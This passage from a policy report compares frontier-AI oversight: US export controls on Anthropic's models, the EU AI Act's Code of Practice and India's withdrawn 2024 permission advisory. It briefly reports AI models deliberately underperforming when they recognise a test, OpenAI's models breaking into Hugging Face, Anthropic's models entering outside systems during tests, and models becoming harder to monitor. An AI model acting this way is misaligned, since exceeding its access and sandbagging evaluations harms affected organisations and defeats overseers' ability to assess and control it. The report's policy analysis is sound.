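| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 to 30 June | Organisations on Lutnick's list | No customers | A small group of partners |
| 1 to 8 July | Approved US organisations, with more under discussion | Everyone | A small group of partners |
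| From 9 July | Approved US organisations, with more under discussion | Everyone | Everyone |

The two partner lists had different legal force. OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. Lutnick's list was binding because export law barred Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to foreign nationals outside the listed groups without a licence. In mid-July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new frontier models, a decision developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

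Under this arrangement, the partners get the model sooner, but the developer stays under review and cannot yet sell it widely. A trusted-developer exemption would instead let the developer sell to everyone sooner because of its own record, regardless of which customers the government trusted.

Neither company got such an exemption. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and officials had helped test Fable 5, but this did not prevent the order. The commitments Anthropic made afterwards will mean more review of its future models.

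Anthropic won this relief partly through its conduct. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited the company's engagement with "significant progress" and noted its promises alongside its safeguards. But the relief only eased a restriction that the government had placed on Anthropic itself. It covered one model and did not entitle the company to a shorter review of the next.

### Does the US now license frontier models?

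"Licensing" is a literal description for Anthropic's two models, because after 12 June the company needed a licence before foreign nationals could use them. In practice, this also prevented Americans from using them. The White House's claim that it does not approve releases is hard to reconcile with a letter listing the organisations that could have Mythos 5.

The dispute is about whether the same now applies to other developers. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps amount to one. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or public transparency. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from powers Congress granted for other purposes.

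In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) wrote that people had wondered since 12 June whether the government was singling Anthropic out or starting a policy for the whole industry. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 within two weeks showed that Anthropic was not the only target, which points towards a policy. However, OpenAI agreed, so it is unclear what would have happened if it had refused.

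In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward if it did not want to. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the review route in the June executive order. That route is supposed to be voluntary, but Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, presented those controls as the consequence of not taking it, so companies would be unwise to treat the review as optional.

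Under a normal licensing system, applicants also know what they must prove, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. The government had published none of this when it restricted the three models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the result the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release. That criticism fits Fable 5 better than GPT-5.6, which officials saw before launch.

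Some evidence also suggests that the administration saw the Anthropic order as an exception. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had secured the executive order's clause against licensing, defended the controls and said that the issue "should be easily resolved", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Sacks probably had little reason to support a permanent permit system after working to exclude one. But even if officials did not intend such a system, after Kessler's testimony developers have to plan for the possibility that the government will block a launch, which is much of what critics mean by licensing in practice.

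### A security measure or pressure on Anthropic?

Anthropic's own description of its model supports the case that the security response was reasonable. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so any report of a way around those safeguards deserved urgent attention. Officials checked Amazon's report with a specialist agency and asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they used the law. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

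The scope of the order is harder to defend on security grounds. Mythos 5's partners already had a version without the cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was a weak reason to take Mythos 5 from them. The order also deprived defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. If the government was concerned about the specific abilities Amazon had demonstrated, it left other models on the market that had the same abilities, according to Anthropic's tests. Reddie adds that no developer can currently make a useful frontier model impossible to jailbreak, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal would keep every such model off the market.

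Other critics suspect that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had been in a contract dispute with the Defense Department since February. After the order, an official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had wanted to give it a chance were having second thoughts. Commerce used export controls on Anthropic, but officials only made a request to OpenAI.

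However, the difference in treatment has a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6 and agreed to wait, while Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and did not agree to withdraw it. The request to OpenAI and the return of Fable 5 within three weeks also fit poorly with a plan to destroy one company. Given the officials' anger, it is plausible that the dispute made them lose patience sooner or issue a broader order, but their anger does not show that they invented the security concern.

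Whatever its motive, the order gave the government leverage. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Evidence that officials had held Fable 5 to the same standard as its competitors would count strongly against the charge of retaliation. The four members of Congress sought such evidence on 18 June, when they asked Lutnick for the results of any tests the department had run on other companies' models.

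## The EU's rules: a safety report at release and relief for similar models

The European Union regulates the most capable AI models by law, but developers do not need its permission to release one. Under the 2024 AI Act, the developer tests its own model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends a report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand changes or impose fines afterwards, powers that the US executive order does not give to anyone.

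### Which models carry the extra duties

The Act applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into other companies' products. Some of these count as models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), developers of such models must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

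A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. That is a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold Belfield describes, so the EU rule covers more models. The Commission can change the figure as technology improves.

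The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, so a developer will often have to notify the Commission before training ends. The developer can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument weak, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, and it must publish a list of all models in the class. The European Commission's *Article 52* contains these steps but no waiting period, so a developer that has notified the Commission can continue training and release the model before it gets a reply.

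### From a list of risks to a decision

The Act describes the duties only in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives a more detailed procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

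A company that signs first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit risk in all its models. The framework must define levels of danger and state when the company expects to reach the next one. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets a copy within five business days of approval. It therefore sees the company's general method at least a week before launch, but may not see any results for the new model.

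For each model, the company then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. For every risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. This list of risks is almost the opposite of China's, which concentrates on political content.

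Next the company tests the model. The Code sets standards for how the testing is done, but no questions or pass marks. Testers should try to draw out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of a realistic attacker. They should guard against a model that deliberately does badly because it has recognised the test. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which CAISI often gets in the US. Suitable methods include benchmarks, red-team tests and "uplift" studies, which typically compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

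The company combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It then compares this with the danger levels in its own framework, adding a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. It may release the model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the process.

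The developer therefore sets the limit and decides whether its model has stayed within it. Two companies could set different limits for cyberattacks and both comply. The Code restricts this discretion a little by requiring that the levels be measurable, that the company justify them, and that at least one lie above what the model can do. CSET called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and described it as a minimum standard. One advantage of the approach is that tests can change as fast as the models do, whereas China's published question counts and pass marks have barely changed since 2024.

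### The report and its deadline

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It contains all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It also describes the safeguards, the security measures and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

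A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any new information that changes the overall risk. The interim report does not have to include test results, so the public could be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence behind the developer's reasons.

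After release, the company must update the report if something seriously weakens the report's case, such as an accident or a large gain in capability. If the company itself makes the change, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It must also send an update on its most capable models every six months. These rules track changes better than China's list of filings, but both depend on the developer to recognise that a change matters.

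The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report if its model has helped to disrupt critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### When outsiders must test the model

The Code requires qualified outside evaluators, as well as the company itself, to test the model for each systemic risk before release. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing, and be independent of the developer, financially and otherwise. The developer may not store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to do well on the same test.

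The Code lets a company skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second is when the company searched early for qualified testers, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception prevents a shortage of experts from blocking a release, but it gives companies little reason to help train more of them.

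After release, the company must also give some outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate if they publish what they find. It can ask them to delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. The duty to provide access also does not apply to a model that is similarly safe or safer.

### What counts as a similar model

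To claim similarity, a company first needs a "safe reference model". This can be a model that went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or one that has since been through the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received, though not necessarily approved. The company must also know the reference model well, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

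This definition is weakest on older models, because a model from early 2025 can serve as a reference even though nobody assessed it under the Code. The drafters may have reasoned that these models had been in public use without disaster and that newer models would soon make them irrelevant.

The company then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

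- The company does not foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin or a small gain that does not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think it greater.

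A model that meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators before or after release. If it meets them for every risk, the company also doesn't have to send six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the Model Report. The company still has to identify risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send a report, which must also justify the claim of similarity.

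The benchmark condition limits this relief mostly to smaller, cheaper or specialised versions of a model. A new flagship rarely qualifies because it nearly always scores higher than the last one. This limit is sensible because outside testers are most useful when a model can do something new. However, a light-weight benchmark may miss a new ability that it was not designed to find, and the third condition covers only differences that the developer knows about.

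Small gains could also add up. A model that qualifies as similar can apparently become the reference for the next one, because it too has been assessed and reported. If each new version scores one point higher, and the company reasonably treats one point as immaterial, the fifth version would be five points above the last model that outsiders tested. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to account for uncertainty, but does not limit the length of such a chain.

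If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or to complete the tests it skipped.

### A successor to a reported model

Suppose a developer released a model called Alpha in January, after a full assessment with outside evaluators, and sent the AI Office its report. In June it wants to release two successors. Beta is a new flagship, and Beta Mini is a smaller version that costs less to run. Both used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, so the developer has notified the Commission of each. It runs a benchmark for each of the four compulsory risks, with these invented scores, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability:

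| Risk | Alpha | Beta Mini | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 45 | 45 | 57 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 29 | 41 |
| Cyberattack | 60 | 58 | 74 |
| Manipulation | 40 | 47 | 52 |

Beta scores higher than Alpha on all four risks, so outside evaluators must test it for each one. Beta Mini scores no higher than Alpha on the three risks other than manipulation. If the developer also finds no new scenario and no worrying difference in design, it can rely on Alpha for those three risks and needs outside evaluators only for manipulation.

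The developer has no evaluators under contract. A public call for them takes 20 business days and testing takes another 20, for a total of eight weeks. The developer can save four weeks by searching for evaluators while the models are still in training. If Beta Mini had scored 40 on manipulation, the developer could have released it without outside evaluators but would still have had to run its own tests.

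The AI Office receives a report on each model on the day of its release. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it may accept interim reports and wait up to three weeks for the rest. In either case, the developer does not need a reply from the Office to release the model.

In September, an incident shows that Alpha is much better at cyberattacks than the January tests suggested. Alpha no longer qualifies as a safe reference, so the developer has until March to find another reference for Beta Mini or have outsiders test it for cyber risk. That is a long time for Beta Mini to stay on the market after the reason for its exemption has gone. But because the two models are so alike, the incident might also undermine the developer's own case for Beta Mini. The developer would then have to update its report within a reasonable time.

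### Relief for the model or for its maker

The Code also has lighter requirements for small and medium-sized companies, and for those somewhat larger. They can put less detail in the Model Report and assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee. They can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, but they are not exempt from them. These provisions probably help few companies, because a training run above the threshold is expensive.

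Open models get no general exemption from the safety chapter. A company can stop protecting a model's weights against theft once it has published them. It can also skip the security measures for a closed model that is less capable than some model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little. The company still has to assess what users could do with the model, and the Code treats the method of release as a possible source of risk. The US framework reportedly excludes open models entirely.

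Companies that sign the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Companies can sign on the same terms whatever their safety record.

| Relief | What the company avoids or postpones | What it depends on |
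|---|---|---|
| Similarly safe or safer model | Outside evaluation, some updates and publication | The model, compared with an earlier one |
| No qualified evaluator available | Outside evaluation before release | The supply of experts |
| Small or medium-sized company | Some detail and some management structure | The developer's size |
| Less capable than a downloadable model | Security measures | The model |
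| Signing the Code | Proving compliance in another way | The developer's commitment |
| Late delivery of the full report | Up to 15 business days | The developer's good faith, in the AI Office's judgement |

The last row comes closest to a trusted-developer exemption, because the AI Office has to judge how the company is behaving. The Code does not define good faith, so it is unclear whether a company's record on earlier models counts or only its conduct in the current release. The benefit is small because the company gets more time for paperwork but still has to finish the same tests before release.

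The relief for similar models is harder to classify. A newcomer that built an exact copy of Beta Mini would probably have to hire outside evaluators for all four risks, because it would not know enough about Alpha. The established developer is better off only because it has evidence about an earlier model. A developer with a bad reputation could use the same relief if it had a suitable reference model.

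### A summary of the training data

Developers of all general-purpose models, not just the most capable, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. On the Commission's form, they list the main kinds of source, such as public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites, users' data and text generated by other models. For scraped material, they list the most heavily used web domains, not individual works.

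Chinese developers must sample the data itself, while an EU summary only describes where the data came from, not how much of it is illegal, false or dangerous. For models with systemic risk, the safety chapter also calls for developers to check their data for signs of tampering and give evaluators relevant information about it, but it does not require anyone outside the company to examine a sample.

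The summary is mainly useful for copyright. A newspaper could learn that a developer scraped its website heavily, but not whether a particular article was used to train the model. A photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of small sites might learn nothing. Developers have commercial reasons to disclose little, since their choice of data helps distinguish their models.

Many developers have published only cursory summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. The answers go to the Commission, so authors and publishers may not see them.

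### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also have a model taken off the market, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

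The AI Office has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

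The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They show that it expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. In practice, the Code is therefore a standard even for companies that did not sign it.

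The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that not every provider got a request, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. This could mean that the Commission favours companies it trusts, or only that it already had their answers. She did not name the companies in either group, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right.

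The Commission's first hard cases were the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models and incidents in which Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reported. But Commission officials said that both companies had told them before publication, according to Euronext. The officials were better placed to know, although they had an interest in seeming well informed.

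The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. In November it followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

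Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The dispute matters most for models that a company uses or tests internally but has not yet sold. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act. If she is right, the EU rules are broader than China's filing system, which excludes internal use. Under the Code, companies are expected to assess risk during development and to stop development if the risk is unacceptable. This gives her view some support, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

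A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned in September that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, later urged EU leaders to use all of these powers. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The criticism is fair, because the developer picks the tests and sets the limits, and a few dozen officials read the reports. Outside evaluators only partly address this, since the developer chooses them too.

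### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU also softened the AI Act in 2026, but mostly for other products. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, effective 2 December 2026.

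The main change for general-purpose models is to their supervision. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system when the same company or group makes both the system and the model behind it. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model therefore deals with one authority instead of up to 27 national ones. The regulation did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the notification procedure, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule, six days after the regulation took effect.

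### Releases delayed or withheld in Europe

Europeans lost access to a frontier model in 2026 because of the American order of June against Fable 5, not because of the EU's rules. White reported that members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic in July about US control over access to such models.

Other delays in Europe have less to do with safety testing. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) attributes slower launches to privacy law, which is separate from the AI Act. It is hard to tell how common such delays are. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

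EU officials have had to wait for access to new models. In May 2026 Regnier said that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model but that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, KFGO reported. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the EU eventually got access. Since August the Commission has been able to require access when it needs to evaluate a model, where before it could only ask. The Act does not oblige a developer to delay the launch until the Commission has finished.

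## India's permission requirement of March 2024 and its withdrawal

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms a two-page letter telling them to get the government's permission before offering certain AI models to the public. It dropped the demand in a replacement letter on 15 March.

The letter "jolted the industry" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) because the government had told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the letter to the approaching national elections and to an answer that Google's chatbot Gemini had given a journalist about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The letter's wording is consistent with this, since it also tells platforms to prevent bias and threats to "the integrity of the electoral process".

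### What the letter required

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) is an advisory, an official letter about how companies should comply with existing law. MeitY addressed it to "all intermediaries / platforms". The law firm Khaitan & Co's *MeitY advisory kickstarts a new regime for AI in India* explains that an intermediary is roughly a company that handles electronic records for somebody else, such as a telecoms operator, cloud host or online marketplace. Indian law does not define "platform".

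The permission clause covered "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, including generative ones. A platform could make them available to users "on Indian Internet" only with "explicit permission of the Government of India". The platform also had to label the output as possibly unreliable, and the ministry suggested a "consent popup" to warn users. In a separate paragraph, the ministry advised platforms to label synthetic media that could be used as misinformation or deepfakes, or to embed a permanent identifier in it.

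MeitY wanted compliance "with immediate effect" and a report within 15 days on the steps taken, a deadline SCC Online calculates as 16 March. Read literally, these terms meant that a chatbot Indians were already using needed permission at once, with no transition period in which to apply.

The ministry cited the Information Technology Act and the intermediary rules of 2021 as its legal basis. These require intermediaries to exercise "due diligence", and a company that fails to can lose its safe harbour, the protection from liability for what its users post. The ministry warned in its letter that breaches of the Act or the rules could lead to prosecution, but it cited no provision that requires permission to launch a product. The only rule it cited by number, 3(1)(b), concerns unlawful content.

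### Which models were "under-testing"?

Readers interpreted "under-testing", the term that triggered the permission requirement, in different ways. Deccan Herald's *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term* took it to mean that testing or training was still going on. The Internet Governance Project wrote "under-tested", which suggests too little testing. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, wrote of "untested" platforms. A developer that had finished its own tests would need no permission on Deccan Herald's reading or the minister's. If the term meant "under-tested", someone would first have to decide how much testing was enough.

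"Unreliable" is broader still, because every language model sometimes produces false statements. The clause itself refers to the "inherent fallibility" of the output. If that fallibility is inherent, testing could never take a model out of the category, and every chatbot in India would have needed permission indefinitely.

### The exemption for start-ups

On Monday 4 March, Chandrasekhar posted on X that the advisory was aimed at "significant platforms" and that the permission requirement "will not apply to startups". He did not define either group. The 2021 rules define a class of "significant social media intermediaries" by number of registered users, but a chatbot is not a social network, and Chandrasekhar did not say he meant this class.

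The post also left the letter, an official text addressed to everyone, unchanged. A start-up that launched without permission would have had only a minister's social media post to rely on.

The exemption spared companies a wait of unknown length, because MeitY had set itself no deadline for answering requests. It also spared them the expense of testing and approval. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) reports that start-ups had complained about this expense. But many start-ups build their products on a large company's model. If Google had needed permission for Gemini, a homework app that called Gemini would have had to wait too, even if a start-up had made it.

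There is a reasonable safety argument for starting with large platforms. A false answer about how to vote does more damage if a hundred million people use the chatbot, and a ministry with few technical staff has to set priorities. However, having fewer users does not make a small developer's model itself any safer. Ten people can download a capable open model, fine-tune it to remove its refusals and put it online, probably without a red team. The number of users matters least for deepfakes, one of the letter's main concerns, because someone can make a fake video with an obscure tool and spread it on the country's largest networks.

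Chandrasekhar did not explain whether a start-up that gained ten million users in a month would then have to apply for permission, or whether it could keep its product online while it waited.

This relief was based on the developer's size, regardless of its record, so it was not a trusted-developer exemption. It also went further than the EU's relief for small companies, which does not exempt them from the outside tests.

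### Objections from founders and lawyers

Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). The exemption was hard to apply to companies like Perplexity, which was young but had a product available worldwide. Neither the letter nor the minister's post makes clear whether it was exempt.

The practical objections are hard to answer. The letter does not specify a test, a pass mark or the documents an applicant should send. It does not identify the office that would decide, set a time limit for the decision or provide for an appeal. A company that wanted to comply on 2 March could have written to the ministry, but would not have known what information to include.

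In a post quoted in The Wire's *Govt now says AI advisory only advisory, not regulatory framework*, Chandrasekhar defended the procedure as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. A label warning users about errors might help a company in court, but government permission would help only if it limited the company's liability, and the advisory contains no such promise.

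Lawyers also doubted the letter's legal force. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, and The Wire asked which law this one was based on. It was also unclear whether the Information Technology Act covered the companies concerned, because an intermediary handles other people's material, while a chatbot writes its own answers. More than two years later, a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, and the minister Jitin Prasada replied that it depends on the service and what the AI system does (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

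The letter could put pressure on companies despite its doubtful legal basis, because it came from the ministry that oversees the intermediary rules, set a deadline and mentioned prosecution. A large platform would probably have treated it much as American developers treat requests from Washington. If a company had challenged the letter in court, it might have been told that the letter was only advice.

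### The replacement of 15 March

MeitY issued a new advisory one day before the status reports were due. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, attributes the revision to the public debate. The main changes, some of them from a comparison in Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*, were these:

| | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Required | Not required |
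| Label warning that output may be unreliable | Required | Required |
| Way of informing users | A "consent popup", as a suggestion | A popup or something equivalent |
| Content that platforms must keep out | Content unlawful under the Information Technology Act and its rules | Also content unlawful under other laws |
| Start of compliance | Immediately | Immediately |

The ministry sent the new advisory to eight significant social media intermediaries "for now", according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). The text again applied to all intermediaries, but this limited distribution came close to the division by size that Chandrasekhar had announced.

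The new version requires much less of a developer, who can prepare a label in an afternoon without delaying a launch. The label may also help a user who would otherwise trust a wrong answer about medicine or voting. But it does not change the model or give anyone outside the company evidence about it, and a person who wants to produce propaganda will ignore the warning. Only the labelling of synthetic media, which Business Today describes as the new focus, helps against deliberate misuse, and only if the label survives when people copy and edit the file.

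Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the reversal as a sign of agility. The ministry deserves credit for dropping a bad rule within two weeks, but Sinha's description of the original rule as "rushed" seems fairer. Most of the objections were obvious from the text, and a short consultation would have revealed them before companies had to worry about prosecution.

### The guidelines of 2025 and a testing institute

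India had not reinstated the permission requirement by 5 November 2025, when the government published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines are based on seven principles and assign the AI Safety Institute to conduct research, draft standards and test for safety. The institute is part of the government's IndiaAI Mission and did not exist in March 2024.

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that existing laws and sector regulators were enough for now. It called its policy "techno-legal", meaning it combines legal safeguards with technical tools. The Press Information Bureau (2025) gives the example of state-funded research into deepfake detection, privacy protection and cybersecurity.

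The government has asked for tests before release of the models it funds. Officials told developers backed by the IndiaAI Mission to build "stringent stress testing" for bias into their work before deployment, including for stereotypes about caste, gender, food, region, language and religion, according to TelecomLive's *Government tells IndiaAI developers to fix bias checks in AI models*. By July 2026 the mission had identified proposals for 20 Indian models, 12 of them large. The developers test their own models, and the request doesn't cover the foreign chatbots that prompted the 2024 letter.

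### A return to testing before release?

The government's position changed in 2026. A new coordinating body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, began work in April and planned to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). On 9 July, MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the ministry would start consulting and drafting.

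By then, powerful foreign models were a security concern. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that India was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. India wanted to use Anthropic's model to check its own digital infrastructure, which would make it a trusted partner rather than a reviewer. The talks still matter for any future review, because Indian testers, like British ones, may depend on Washington for early access to American models.

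The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, focusing on AI safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he said the risks of AI now warranted a law, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. He also urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

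In mid-November Akila News (2026), a Gujarati-language news site, reported that the government was considering compulsory safety tests before the public release of advanced models. The most powerful models might get separate rules, and regulators of banking, stock markets and telecoms might set their own. The public would have about 60 days to comment on the consultation paper, and legislation could follow in Parliament's budget session. None of this was final, according to the report. By 6 December the paper had still not appeared, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The budget session normally begins around the end of January, so a 60-day comment period would now overlap with it.

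Officials may already have a less formal way to hold up a launch. Nadkarni describes a dispute in the summer of 2026 over a plan to introduce usernames on WhatsApp, which MeitY feared would help impostors. The ministry's notices led people to ask whether it was using the safe-harbour rules as an approval procedure for new products. The dispute did not involve AI, but the 2024 advisory was based on the same rules.

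### Permission needs someone able to grant it

Article 17 of China's measures is as vague as the 2024 letter, so vagueness does not fully explain why the letter failed. China backed its review with a published standard and with officials who tried out the models, while MeitY announced its requirement without a standard or a testing body.

A ministry in that position can approve every application on paper, which adds delay without assuring safety. It can also leave applications unanswered, which amounts to a ban, or decide by its own impression of each model. Companies had particular reason to fear the last of these, because the advisory followed a chatbot's answer about the prime minister. A published test would have told them what to fix and given them some protection against a political decision.

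India is better prepared now, though it is hard to tell by how much. The AI Safety Institute has a mandate to test, but *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026, still called for such an institute, which suggests that the existing one is little known as a tester. A week later Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, said India lacked its own benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). India could borrow foreign tests for hacking or weapons, where the danger is much the same everywhere. It would have to write its own tests for caste stereotypes or election falsehoods in Indian languages, and finish them before a permission rule took effect so that developers would know what they had to pass.

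## US state laws and bills: disclosure, licences and safe harbours

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to assess their own models and publish a summary, but no state official has to accept the summary before release. This is roughly the opposite of India's approach, which required permission but set no test for granting it.

### What California requires on release day

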